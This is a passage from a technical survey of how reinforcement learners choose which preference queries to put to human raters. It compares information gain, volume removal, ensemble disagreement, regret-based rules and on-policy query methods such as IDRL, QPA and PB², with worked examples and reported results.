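
Information gain subtracts the rater's own uncertainty from the total uncertainty about the answer. The rater's answer to A has an entropy of 0.47 bits whichever candidate is correct, so A's score is $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$. B's score is $1 - 1 = 0$.

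Disagreement also gets this example right, and it usually approximates information gain fairly well. When the candidates' predictions are close together, information gain is roughly the variance divided by $2\ln 2 \cdot \bar p(1-\bar p)$. The two rules can differ when the average prediction is fairly close to 0 or 1. Predictions of 0.65 and 0.35 have a higher variance than predictions of 0.99 and 0.75 (0.023 against 0.014), but a lower information gain (0.07 bits against 0.11). With predictions of 0.99 and 0.75, the rater will probably pick the first clip, but picking the second would almost rule out the candidate that predicted 0.99.

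### Questions that people can answer

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, used an example much like this one to argue against volume removal. They also proved that a query with two identical clips always gets the highest possible volume-removal score. Volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the best query tends to stop at a more useful one before it finds this optimum.

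Even when the clips differ, the rule can select pairs that nobody could tell apart. If the speed a rater prefers for a robot could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, the query that splits the range in half might show the robot reaching for a plate at 4.9 and at 5.1 metres per second. One answer from a rater who never errs would halve the range, as in the bisection example, but a real person would be guessing.

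In simulations with 100 artificial users on each of four tasks, Bıyık and colleagues found that information gain learned the reward weights faster than volume removal on every task. It also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, and slightly fewer than random queries. They then ran a study with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 queries from each rule without knowing which rule had produced them. People rated the information-gain queries as easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour produced by the reward learned with information gain.

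This is good evidence that information gain is a better rule than volume removal when the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. Finding the best sequence of queries is computationally intractable, but the learner doesn't lose much by choosing one query at a time. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling errors, choosing this way gets at least 95% of the best sequence's information with three times as many queries.

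### Why a batch needs variety

Choosing queries one at a time is slow because the rater has to wait after each answer while the learner updates its candidates and searches for the next query. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) mentions that participants in an earlier user study complained about the speed. Choosing queries in batches shortens the wait and lets several raters work in parallel, but the learner must pick every query in a batch before it receives any of its answers.

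The ten highest-scoring queries are a poor set to ask. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) explain in *APReL*, which describes their software library for these methods, that the top queries tend to be nearly identical, so answering one makes most of the others redundant.

The two-reward example shows how much information this can lose. Query A provides 0.53 bits. If the learner asks it again and the rater's errors are independent, the second answer adds only 0.21 bits. A different query about an unrelated part of the reward could have added another 0.53 bits. The scores of ten copies of A sum to 5.3 bits, but their answers can't provide more than 1 bit in total, because they only help decide between two candidates.

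A varied batch can still include many queries with obvious answers, so Bıyık and Sadigh filter by score first. From 500,000 random queries, their learner keeps the 200 with the highest scores. In a method they call successive elimination, it then repeatedly finds the two most similar queries in this set and drops the one with the lower score, until ten remain. Other versions sort the 200 queries into ten clusters and take the most central query from each.

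Bıyık and colleagues later replaced these shortcuts with a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours items which are both high-scoring and different from each other. In its simplest form, a pair of queries with scores $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity $s$ gets the weight

$$q_1^2\, q_2^2\,(1 - s^2).$$

Two nearly identical queries with scores of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.95 get a weight of 0.006 as a pair. Replacing one of them with a quite different query, with a score of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.2 to the remaining query, raises the pair's weight to 0.022, so the more varied pair is preferred even though one of its scores is lower.

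Bıyık and Sadigh's theoretical guarantee for volume removal is weaker for batches. It multiplies the number of queries by the batch size, because they count only the best query in each batch and assume that the rest remove no volume.

### The 2021 benchmark of imperfect raters

Most early tests used a simulated rater that either never erred or followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with six simulated raters, five of them imperfect in different ways.

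| Simulated rater | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the segment with the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistake | Picks the worse segment 10% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both segments are poor |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 10% less weight than the one after it |

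The myopic rater imitates someone who remembers mainly the end of a clip. In a 50-step segment, the first step counts less than 1% as much as the last. The thresholds for the skip and equal raters rise as the agent improves, so the skip rater skips a pair it would have judged earlier in training.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms often did badly with the stochastic and mistake raters, which give wrong answers. But on the Quadruped walking task, the skip and equal raters were more useful than the oracle, which is never wrong. Letting raters decline a query or declare a tie can therefore be more useful than forcing them to choose, at least on a hard task.

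Lee and colleagues compared selection rules on the Quadruped using PEBBLE, an algorithm that first explores without reward and rescores all its past experience whenever the reward model changes. Ensemble disagreement and predictive entropy both did better than random selection. A rule that only spread the queries out as widely as possible did no better than random and took longer to compute. Hybrid rules, which filtered queries by uncertainty and then spread out the remaining ones, didn't beat uncertainty alone. This weakens the case for variety, although Lee and colleagues measured similarity crudely, by the distance between the raw states in two pairs of segments.

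In their figures for the equal rater, disagreement and entropy produced more ties than the other rules, yet the agents performed better. A tie can be informative because it indicates that two segments have about the same total reward. Query B in the example was worthless because both candidates already predicted a toss-up, but candidates may have disagreed beforehand about a pair that turns out to be a tie.

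All of these results come from one task, with ten runs per rule, and Lee and colleagues concluded that the effects of design choices vary from task to task. They also tried asking more of the queries early or late in training, but on most tasks neither gave a large gain over an even schedule.

### Uncertainty in a neural network

A reward with three known features has three weights, and a learner can easily sample thousands of candidates for them. Uncertainty is much harder to track in a neural network. Even a small one, with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units, has 5,377 weights, and recording the uncertainty in each weight and how their errors correlate takes a table of 29 million numbers.

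The common shortcut is an ensemble, often of three to five networks that start from different random weights and train on the same labels. Training more of them takes a lot of compute. A handful of networks is also a small sample of all the rewards that fit the labels, and their predictions may match in places where the labels provide no evidence.

PreferenceEKF, a method that Yutai Zhou and Erdem Bıyık describe in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (September 2026), instead restricts the network to a small number of directions in which its weights can change. It works as follows:

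1. The learner trains one network on eight labelled queries for 420 steps and saves 200 snapshots of its weights along the way.
2. From the snapshots, it computes up to 200 directions that capture how the weights varied. From then on the weights are $\theta = \theta_* + Az$, where $\theta_*$ is the last snapshot, the columns of $A$ are the directions, and $z$ is a list of 200 numbers.
3. It represents its belief about $z$ by a bell-shaped distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, a table of 40,000 numbers.
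4. It draws 100 values of $z$, which gives 100 candidate rewards, and asks the query with the highest information gain.
5. It updates the belief with the answer and returns to step 4.

The update in the last step is an extended Kalman filter. Engineers use Kalman filters to track a moving object from noisy measurements. Here the network's weights take the place of the object's position, and each label is a measurement. Let $\hat p$ be the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first segment, $h$ its gradient with respect to $z$, $v$ the assumed noise in a label, and $y$ the answer, 1 or 0. For a single prediction, the update is

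$$K = \frac{\Sigma h}{h^\top \Sigma h + v}, \qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + K(y - \hat p), \qquad \Sigma_{\text{new}} = \Sigma - K h^\top \Sigma.$$

The mean moves in proportion to the prediction error, $y - \hat p$, and the uncertainty shrinks along the directions that the query tested. The filter is called "extended" because it approximates the curved Bradley-Terry formula with a straight line near the current estimate.

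In an example with just one direction, the difference between the two segments' totals is $10z$, where $z$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.07, and $v$ is set to 0.07, as Zhou and Bıyık do. The model predicts a probability of 0.5 that the rater will pick the first segment, and the gradient of this prediction with respect to $z$ is 2.5. If the rater picks the first segment, the mean of $z$ rises to 0.17, the predicted probability for that pair rises to 0.85, and the variance of $z$ falls by 86%.

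The gradient is largest when the prediction is 0.5 and close to zero when the model is confident. This protects the model from accidental wrong answers, but it also slows the correction of a model that is confident and wrong. If the same model had started with a prediction of 0.99, a contradicting answer would have changed the difference in totals by 1.0, compared with 1.7 when the prediction started at 0.5.

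### What PreferenceEKF gained from choosing

Zhou and Bıyık tested the method on 12 datasets of recorded behaviour from the D4RL benchmark, which includes running robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. For each dataset, the learner could ask 60 queries from a pool of 150,000. A simulated rater answered the queries and got roughly 5–15% wrong. They measured reward fit by the log-likelihood on 3,000 held-out queries.

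PreferenceEKF matched or beat four other ways of estimating a network's uncertainty, and it was much faster because each update uses only the newest label. A run took 12 minutes, while the ensemble of five networks took about five times as long and sampling the last layer's weights took 13 hours. PreferenceEKF kept its advantage in fit when every method used five candidates, so the advantage didn't come from having more candidates.

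An appendix compares each method's results on chosen queries with its results on random ones, to separate the value of choosing queries from the value of the method. The measure is the normalised area under the learning curve, which is larger when the fit improves sooner.

| Method | Gain from choosing queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
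| Sampling the last layer | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the trained weights, and dropout generates its candidates by switching off random parts of one network. Choosing queries clearly helped three of the five methods. It did little or nothing for PreferenceEKF, and Zhou and Bıyık acknowledge that the chosen queries only matched the random ones.

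With chosen queries, PreferenceEKF finished 0.05 ahead of the ensemble. By these averages, PreferenceEKF with random queries would still be about 0.04 ahead of an ensemble that chose every query by information gain. Switching to a better way of learning from the labels therefore helped more than choosing better queries.

The selection rule mattered too. When Zhou and Bıyık replaced information gain with disagreement or entropy, chosen queries no longer beat random ones for either of the two best methods, PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling. With disagreement, PreferenceEKF did much worse than with random queries on two datasets. The entropy result, at least, fits the theory, because entropy can't distinguish a query on which the candidate rewards disagree from one on which they all rate the two options about equally.

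PreferenceEKF's results depended heavily on the assumed noise levels, which a real project would have to set without 3,000 spare labels to guide the choice. Policies trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well whichever method was used.

### Choosing pairs with clearly different motion

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) more directly targets questions that people can answer. Its rule for robot arms selects comparisons using only the motion of the robot's hand, without the reward model. A segment in which the hand barely moves gives a rater little information about the task, and two segments with similar motion are hard to compare.

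The learner draws random pairs of segments and computes two scores for each. The motion score is

$$m = \frac{1}{\sum_t \hat f_0(\mathbf{p}_t) + \sum_t \hat f_1(\mathbf{p}_t)},$$

where $\mathbf{p}_t$ is the hand's position at step $t$, the two sums run over the two segments, and $\hat f$ estimates how densely a segment's positions cluster around that point. If the hand stays in one place, the density is high and the score is low. The learner keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest motion scores. For these it finds each segment's main axis of motion, $\mathbf{v}_0$ and $\mathbf{v}_1$, and picks the pairs with the lowest $d = \mathbf{v}_0 \cdot \mathbf{v}_1$. (The formula has a flaw, in that an axis has no forward or backward direction. The sign of $d$ is therefore arbitrary, and the score can't tell whether two hands moving along the same line are going the same way.)

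Ni and colleagues tested the full method on six simulated tasks, such as opening a door or a window, with a budget of 250 or 1,000 labels for each task. It succeeded 97% of the time when added to an existing algorithm called MRN, and 86% when added to PEBBLE. The five competing methods averaged between 53% and 70%. On the door-lock task, the MRN version reached nearly 100% success with 250 labels, while the other methods needed at least 1,000. Ni and colleagues claim at least a fourfold gain in label efficiency.

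Part of that gain comes from a bonus that SENIOR gives the agent for visiting unfamiliar states that resemble those in the labelled segments. When Ni and colleagues removed the bonus and kept the rule for choosing queries, the method still beat plain MRN, which selects by ensemble disagreement. The rule accounted for most of the improvement on the door-lock task, but the bonus mattered more on a handle-pressing task. The experiment didn't test the same method with random queries, so it doesn't show how much the rule improves on random selection.

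The labels also came from a program that always picks the segment with the higher true reward, however hard the comparison would be for a person, so easier comparisons can't explain the simulated results. Avoiding segments without useful motion may explain them, because a reward model can learn little from two clips of a stationary arm. Performance fell sharply when Ni and colleagues made 10% of the labels wrong, so easier comparisons could bring a further benefit with human raters by reducing labeling errors, but measuring that benefit would require a study with human raters.

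### Why chosen queries often win by so little

Some queries teach more than others, and a learner working with a few known features can tell which. The advantage is much less reliable with neural networks. In the 2017 experiments, choosing queries by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random on some tasks, and PreferenceEKF gained almost nothing from a far more careful selection rule. Random selection is also hard to beat for language models. This is puzzling because the theory suggests random queries should waste many labels.

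Poor uncertainty estimates probably explain some of the failures, but a more likely explanation for the differences between methods is that a weak learner has more to gain from good queries, while a strong one already gets most of what it needs from random ones. Dropout, which other researchers have criticised for poor uncertainty estimates, was the only method in Zhou and Bıyık's comparison whose chosen queries did worse on average than its random ones. But the ensemble gained the most from choosing queries, even though it had only five candidates. PreferenceEKF gained almost nothing, although its predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies of the answers better than any other method's in a calibration test on one dataset.

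Redundant batches can't explain the PreferenceEKF result either, because that learner chose its queries one at a time. Redundancy matters more for methods such as PEBBLE, which used up to 200 queries per session in the B-Pref experiments. Even there, the hybrid rules didn't improve on uncertainty alone.

Queries that people can't answer reliably are a better explanation for results with human raters. Choosing queries by information gain is supposed to avoid them, but the calculation depends on an assumed level of rater consistency, $\beta$. Suppose that one candidate reward function scores the first segment 1 higher than the second, and the other scores it 1 lower. If the learner assumes $\beta = 5$, the expected gain is 0.94 bits, but if the rater's true $\beta$ is 1, the answer provides only 0.16 bits. A learner that overestimates its raters' consistency will therefore keep choosing close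 comparisons and get little from them. Crowd-sourced labels make this worse, because several people with different preferences can look like one very inconsistent rater. That may be why choosing queries didn't help in Zhou and Bıyık's test with such labels.

The way researchers measure success may also favour random queries. The held-out comparisons usually come from the same recordings as the pool, so a random set of queries resembles the test, while a set chosen by a selection rule concentrates on unusual pairs. Held-out accuracy and average log-likelihood also count every pair equally, even pairs of bad segments that a trained agent would never produce. Some newer rules therefore score a query by how much its answer should improve the policy, not by how much it should improve the reward as a whole.

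## Whether the reward must fit everywhere

When labels are few, it may be best to fit the reward only where it affects the choice of policy. As the example of the 100 outcomes showed, a reward can lead to the best choice even if it orders all the other outcomes at random. But the best outcome isn't known in advance, so the learner has to estimate which parts of the reward matter while its estimate of the reward is still uncertain.

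Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the idea with a robot that collects food for a person. It can take only four steps, walls block some of its routes, and it can ask the person to rate each of four foods. Only two routes could be the best. Both include the cherry and neither includes the pear, so which is better depends only on the apple and the corn. Two ratings are enough to choose between the routes, while a method that tries to learn the whole reward asks for all four.

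### How Information Directed Reward Learning picks a query

The algorithm, known as IDRL, starts from a probability distribution over reward functions, which represents the learner's current belief. The learner then repeats four steps:

1. Draw several reward functions at random from this belief.
2. Train a policy for each one. Each of these candidate policies would be the best if its reward function were the true one.
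3. Find the two candidates whose difference in expected return is most uncertain.
4. Ask the query whose answer should reduce that uncertainty most, and update the belief.

After the last query, the learner trains a final policy on its average estimate of the reward.

The expected return of a policy is $G(\pi) = f^\pi \cdot r$, where $r$ lists the reward of every state and $f^\pi$ lists how often the policy is expected to visit each one. For two policies, let $v = f^{\pi_1} - f^{\pi_2}$. If the belief about the rewards is a bell curve with covariance $\Sigma$, then

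$$\mathrm{Var}[G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2)] = v^\top \Sigma\, v.$$

A state that both policies visit equally often has a zero in $v$, so uncertainty about its reward doesn't count.

Suppose the food robot's uncertainty about each food has a variance of 1, and that one route collects the apple and the other the corn. The difference in return then has a variance of 2. Rating the apple exactly reduces this variance to 1, and also rating the corn reduces it to 0. Rating the cherry or the pear instead leaves it at 2. Ordinary information gain would score all four ratings equally, because each removes the same amount of uncertainty about the reward.

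Lindner and colleagues considered a more direct target, the identity of the best policy. But the learner would then have to track a probability for every possible policy, which is intractable, and it might use queries to distinguish two policies with almost the same return.

### Better behaviour without a better overall fit

The experiments tested IDRL on two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged ant, which had to move along a corridor of 13 cells and stop at a goal. A simulated rater scored short clips numerically instead of comparing them. The clips came from a fixed exploration policy that travelled the whole corridor. The table gives the regret after 20 queries, averaged over 30 runs.

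| Method | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain on the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

IDRL first chose clips near the starting position, then clips from other parts of the corridor as the learned policy began to move along it. The other methods spread their queries along the whole corridor.

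The learned reward was not clearly more accurate overall, measured by the cosine similarity of its weights to the true ones. In three smaller environments, IDRL usually had a higher average error over all states than the competing methods, but it produced better policies. This is direct evidence that a learner can improve behaviour without improving the reward's overall fit.

The corridor is a favourable case for IDRL, however, because its reward has 39 features, three for each cell, so a rating from one cell gives little information about the next. In a driving simulator whose reward depended on just a few weights, every query tested those same weights, and IDRL was only slightly better than ordinary information gain.

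Saving queries this way also takes more computing time, because the learner has to keep training candidate policies. A swimmer run took about 40 hours, compared with 2 to 3 hours for the simpler methods. Updating the candidates only once cut this to about 20 hours but tripled the regret.

For larger problems, Lindner and colleagues replaced the exact belief with a neural network and an approximate bell curve over its last layer. They tested this version on eight standard control tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons each. It learned faster than the alternatives on average and was clearly better on a hopping robot. It did worse than uniform sampling on a few tasks, including HalfCheetah (a running robot), the only task on which they had tuned the method's settings. Each run took about 80 hours on a graphics processor, four times as long as the alternatives.

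### Asking where a mistake would cost most

A simpler rule uses the size of the possible mistake. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, describe robot paths by their costs, which are weighted sums of known features. Let $P$ be the best path under the weights $w_P$, and $Q$ the best path under $w_Q$. The regret of choosing $P$ when $w_Q$ is correct is the ratio

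$$r(P \mid w_Q) = \frac{\text{cost of } P \text{ under } w_Q}{\text{cost of } Q \text{ under } w_Q}.$$

The learner adds the corresponding ratio for choosing $Q$ when $w_P$ is correct, then multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both sets of weights to score the pair. The rater then compares the two paths in the highest-scoring pair.

Suppose one candidate reward gives a delivery robot a penalty of 3 per minute and 1 per jolt, and another gives it 1 per minute and 3 per jolt. The best route has 2 minutes and 6 jolts under the first candidate, and 6 minutes and 2 jolts under the second. Each route has a total penalty of 12 under the candidate for which it is best and 20 under the other. Dividing 20 by 12 for each route gives two ratios that add up to 3.33. If both candidates had the same best route, each ratio would be 1 and the sum would be 2, the lowest possible value, however different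 their weights were.

Wilde and colleagues compared this rule, maximum regret, with information gain over ten queries. They measured the error in the weights and the path error, which is how much worse the chosen path is than the best one. In a driving task with four features, maximum regret produced a larger weight error, but the path errors were about equal after ten queries. With more features, information gain still had a median path error of about 0.05 after ten queries, while the path error for maximum regret was close to zero after eight.

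The gap between the two methods was widest for a mobile robot in a building with 18 areas, each with its own penalty or reward. The learner found the best path in nearly all trials after five queries chosen by maximum regret, but its average path error was still about 0.15 after eight chosen by information gain. This happened even though the weight errors were equally poor under both methods. The learner had only 5 to 32 candidate paths to choose from.

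Maximum regret also tends to produce easier questions, because it favours paths with very different costs. In the four-feature driving task, the simulated rater had an average 94% chance of answering correctly with maximum regret and 84% with information gain.

Lindner and colleagues tried maximum regret and got weaker results. They couldn't determine why, because Wilde and colleagues hadn't released their code. Lindner and colleagues had also replaced the ratio of costs with a difference, since ratios stop making sense when rewards can be negative. Maximum regret also has a narrower use than IDRL, because it works only with comparisons of complete paths, while IDRL can use a rating of one clip to decide between two policies.

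### A retest with ten queries

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, tested these ideas on recorded behaviour, with ten comparisons per task. Their own rule trains several reward models and a value function for each. For two recorded trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and two value functions $V_i$ and $V_j$, the score is

$$\left| \big(V_i(\tau_1) - V_i(\tau_2)\big) - \big(V_j(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_2)\big) \right|.$$

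It is high when the two value functions disagree about how much better one trajectory is than the other.

On ten robot-arm tasks, OPRIDE averaged 65.3, IDRL averaged 57.0, and a method that selected queries by ensemble disagreement averaged 30.4. On six maze tasks, their scores were 56.8, 52.8 and 27.1, but Preference Transformer scored 50.4, so the comparison with ensemble disagreement greatly overstates the advantage of focusing on the policy in the mazes.

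OPRIDE differs from these methods in its selection rule, but also in giving less weight to future rewards where its value estimates disagree. To test the rule alone, Yang and colleagues kept this adjustment and changed only the rule on seven robot-arm tasks. Scores averaged 58 for random queries, 57 for disagreement and 83 for OPRIDE's own rule. Two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, account for much of the gain, but OPRIDE's rule also scored highest on the other five.

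Scores on recorded data need some caution, because training keeps the policy close to the recorded actions and can produce decent behaviour even with a useless reward. When Yang and colleagues set the reward to zero everywhere, the policy for a pushing task scored 57.5. OPRIDE scored 59.1 on that task, and IDRL only 30.7. The sweeping task is better evidence, because the policy scored 29.0 with a zero reward and 78.5 with OPRIDE.

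### Query-policy misalignment

IDRL uses a lot of computation to find which policies might be best. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) propose approximating this with much less computation by asking only about the agent's recent behavior. They argue that many selection rules choose segments that the current policy would hardly ever produce. The answers may improve the reward model overall, but the agent can't use them yet. They call this problem query-policy misalignment.

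The first test was a two-dimensional navigation task in which the agent had to reach a goal in the opposite corner. It received eight labels in total, each comparing two five-step segments. Random selection and ensemble disagreement mostly picked segments from places the agent was not currently visiting. Picking recent segments led to significantly better performance. The reward learned this way differed from the true one, but it penalised detours more strictly, which made it more useful for learning the task.

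The full method, QPA, makes two main changes to PEBBLE, the algorithm used in the B-Pref benchmark:

- **Recent queries.** The learner draws random pairs from the last 10 trajectories on most tasks, where PEBBLE keeps 100 and chooses among them by disagreement.
- **Hybrid replay.** Like PEBBLE, the agent learns from a store of past experience, but half of each training batch now comes from the recent trajectories. It therefore practises most where the reward model has fresh labels.

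Hu and colleagues support this with an error bound. Let $Q^\pi$ be the true value of each action under the current policy $\pi$, and $\hat Q^\pi$ the agent's estimate of it. If the learned reward is off by at most $\epsilon$ on average over the policy's own behaviour, then

$$\text{average error of } \hat Q^\pi \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the error from estimating values under the learned reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 can add up to an error of 1. Reward errors in places the policy never visits don't enter the bound. This is only part of what an agent needs, though, because the bound covers the value of what it already does, and to improve it must also judge actions that it rarely takes.

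The results below are averages over five runs with simulated raters. SURF is a competing method that adds labels generated by its own reward model.

| Task (labels) | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk (60) | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker Walk (150) | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah Run (100) | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Humanoid Stand (5,000) | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
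| Drawer Open (3,000), success | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |

On Walker Walk, QPA did better with 60 labels than PEBBLE did with 150. On Drawer Open, the standard deviations were above 40 percentage points for all three preference methods, so the difference there is weak evidence. QPA also cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter ones for training, which could account for some of its lead. But when Hu and colleagues changed only how PEBBLE chooses queries, it still improved considerably on three walking and running tasks.

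This helps explain why random queries are so hard to beat. QPA also picks its queries at random, but from a better pool, and improving the pool helped more than selecting queries carefully from a poor one. The pool can also be too small. Five trajectories were not always better than ten, possibly because the pairs became too similar.

QPA also worked on Cheetah Run with 100 labels from two people, and it learned faster than PEBBLE. Its robot moved more naturally than one trained on simulated labels, which sometimes rolled over. The simulated labels were based only on forward speed, so they ranked a robot that slid forward on its back above one that stood still.

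### Comparisons within one stage

Another way to narrow the fit is to compare only segments from the same stage of a task. *STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) considers tasks done in stages, such as reaching for a window handle and then pulling it. Comparing a good reach with a clumsy pull mostly shows which stage the rater values more, which doesn't help the robot reach or pull better.

The theoretical model is a chain of stages in which every action leads to the next stage. With 100 stages and five actions in each, sorting all 500 stage-action pairs takes about 3,800 error-free comparisons. Sorting the five actions separately within each stage takes 700, and finding only the best action in each takes 400. The separate orderings are enough to find the best policy because the robot never has to choose between actions from different stages.

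Real tasks don't quite have this structure, since a robot can linger in one stage. If holding the handle never earns more reward than hovering near it, the robot may have no reason to move on. Luan and colleagues found that people comparing clips of the window task preferred later segments. They treat this preference as a source of wasted queries, but it could also encourage the robot to finish the task. STAIR therefore seems safer for prioritising queries than as a strict rule. It favours pairs whose states the current policy can move between quickly, which it uses as a sign that they belong to the same stage.

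### Moving to a new environment

If someone opens a wall so that the food robot can reach the pear, its two ratings are no longer enough. Lindner and colleagues concede that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward for other environments, because they designed it to find a good policy in a single environment. They suggest choosing queries for a range of environments instead. More of the reward would then be relevant, so this would require more labels.

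Wilde and colleagues examined how well success in one scenario predicts success in another. They generated 200 estimates for each of 40 simulated users and tested each estimate in the original driving scenario and in five others where the second car started elsewhere. Path error in the original scenario correlated at 0.92 with path error in the new ones, while weight error correlated at only 0.28. With more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. An almost perfect set of weights did work everywhere, but learners rarely get that close with a few queries. A small overall error in the weights therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a new scenario either.

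For the mobile robot, neither error predicted anything about new start and goal positions. Its features were local, so learning the penalties along one route gave little information about the areas on another. Maximum regret also had its greatest advantage over information gain on this task. IDRL succeeded most clearly in the corridor, where the features were also local. Fitting only part of the reward saves the most queries when the parts are independent, but then the learner has the least knowledge to carry over.

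### Behaviour the agent hasn't tried

Asking people to compare only the agent's current behaviour can also leave it stuck with mediocre behaviour. If early labels favour a mediocre region, the agent goes there and its next queries compare segments from that region, so the answers never show that something better exists elsewhere.

Hu and colleagues tested whether broader queries help by taking 20% or 50% of them from the agent's entire stored experience. Performance declined on the locomotion tasks. They conclude that this kind of exploration wastes labels, and leave the search for new behaviour to the agent's reinforcement learning algorithm, which already encourages random variation. But stored experience is mostly what the agent did when it was worse at the task. The test is good evidence against asking about old behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the learner should look for promising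 behaviour that the agent has never tried.

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, test that question more directly. They train three agents on one shared reward model. One agent only maximises the learned reward. The other two also receive a bonus for visiting states that make them easy to tell apart, but only while their predicted return is at least 90% of the first agent's. The rater compares segments from all three. Akrour had already used a bonus for novel behaviour in the 2011 method.

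In one navigation example, QPA and PB² started with the same four labels, which made both favour the wrong region. After 20 labels QPA was still there, while PB² had found a route to the high-reward region. The average returns over five runs are less one-sided. (Higher is better, so −112 beats −127.)

| Task (labels) | QPA | PB² | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation (4) | −406 | −211 | −324 |
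| 2D navigation (10) | −112 | −127 | −165 |
| PointMaze (8) | 31 | 19 | 33 |
| PointMaze (20) | 111 | 146 | 98 |

With four labels on the navigation task, QPA did worse than PEBBLE, which uses older behaviour in its queries, but with ten labels it did best of the three methods. Many of the standard deviations are large, and on PointMaze with eight labels the differences between methods are well within them.

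On larger walking tasks, PB² and QPA performed about equally well when the simulated rater made no errors. When the rater chose at random between segments whose returns differed by less than 10%, PB² reached a return of about 750 on Walker Walk, while QPA reached about 400. Diverse agents therefore help partly because raters can tell their behaviour apart.

Driss and colleagues also tried giving each agent its own reward model from an ensemble, without the bonus. The agents behaved much alike, and the results were close to QPA's. IDRL may have the same problem, because it also relies on sampled rewards to produce different candidate policies. It samples from an approximate bell curve rather than an ensemble, but it too can only compare the policies that its samples lead to.

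The best balance may change during training. For language models, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) proposes starting with diverse answers, so that the model learns broadly what people prefer, and switching to high-quality answers later.

### Rewards that age

A reward fitted to the current policy becomes less useful as that policy changes. For example, in IDRL's corridor experiment, the ant's regret after 20 queries was 2.2 when the learner kept updating its candidate policies. With the same number of queries, regret was 12 when the learner updated them only once, because the later queries were then about differences between outdated policies.

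QPA keeps training the reward model on all the labels collected so far, so the model retains what it learned about earlier behaviour, but those labels don't cover behaviour the agent has yet to produce. On some of the harder tasks, QPA at first learned faster than an agent with the true reward, then stopped improving once the labels ran out. When Hu and colleagues allowed more labels and spread them over the whole of training, QPA often stayed ahead of that agent. The 2017 Pong agent that had all its labels at the start failed for a related reason.

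It is less clear whether a locally fitted reward could be reused to train a new agent in the same environment. In the corridor, the final policies that Lindner and colleagues trained on the finished reward did well. Hu and colleagues measured agents that had trained alongside their reward models, so their results don't rule out the relearning failures that McKinney and colleagues found. Anyone who plans to reuse a reward should test it on a new agent before letting the raters go.

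## What an answer costs and how far it can be trusted

Most of the savings described so far are in the number of queries. They may not reduce people's effort, because a method that changes which queries people see can also change how hard those queries are to answer.

Suppose two methods teach a delivery robot the same reward equally well. The rater compares complete 30-second deliveries in Method A and two-second clips in Method B.

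| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 60 | 400 |
| Time per query | 70 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Total time | 70 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Information per answer | 0.80 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Information per minute | 0.69 bits | 1.44 bits |

Method A needs 85% fewer queries but takes more than twice as much of the rater's time. A graph of performance against the number of queries would still show Method A far ahead. Difficulty affects several of these rows because raters take longer on hard comparisons and get them wrong more often, so each answer contains less information.

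Raters also need time to learn the task before their first answer. For *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues paid people to learn a simple delivery game and compare 50 pairs of short routes. At $15 an hour, the payment of $3.75 corresponds to 15 minutes, or 18 seconds per comparison. In one experiment they discarded the data from 33 of the 60 raters, who had failed a comprehension test or preferred the worst possible outcome. Including those raters' time, each usable answer took about 40 seconds, compared with three to five seconds in the 2017 experiments. Raters spend part of that time learning the game, so asking each person half as many questions would save much less than half of it.

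### Near-ties and when to stop asking

A learner that overestimates its rater's consistency will keep choosing pairs of clips that are almost equally good. If two clips are so similar that the rater picks the better one only 55% of the time, the answer provides at most 0.007 bits of information. An easier question can provide far more, even if the learner can partly predict the answer. For example, if the learner assigns an 80% probability to one clip being better and the rater is right 95% of the time, the answer provides 0.49 bits.

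Information gain makes this trade-off automatically if the learner's model of the rater is right. Bıyık and colleagues add a price for each question. Their learner looks for the query with the highest net value,

$$\max_Q\ \left[ I(Q) - c(Q) \right],$$

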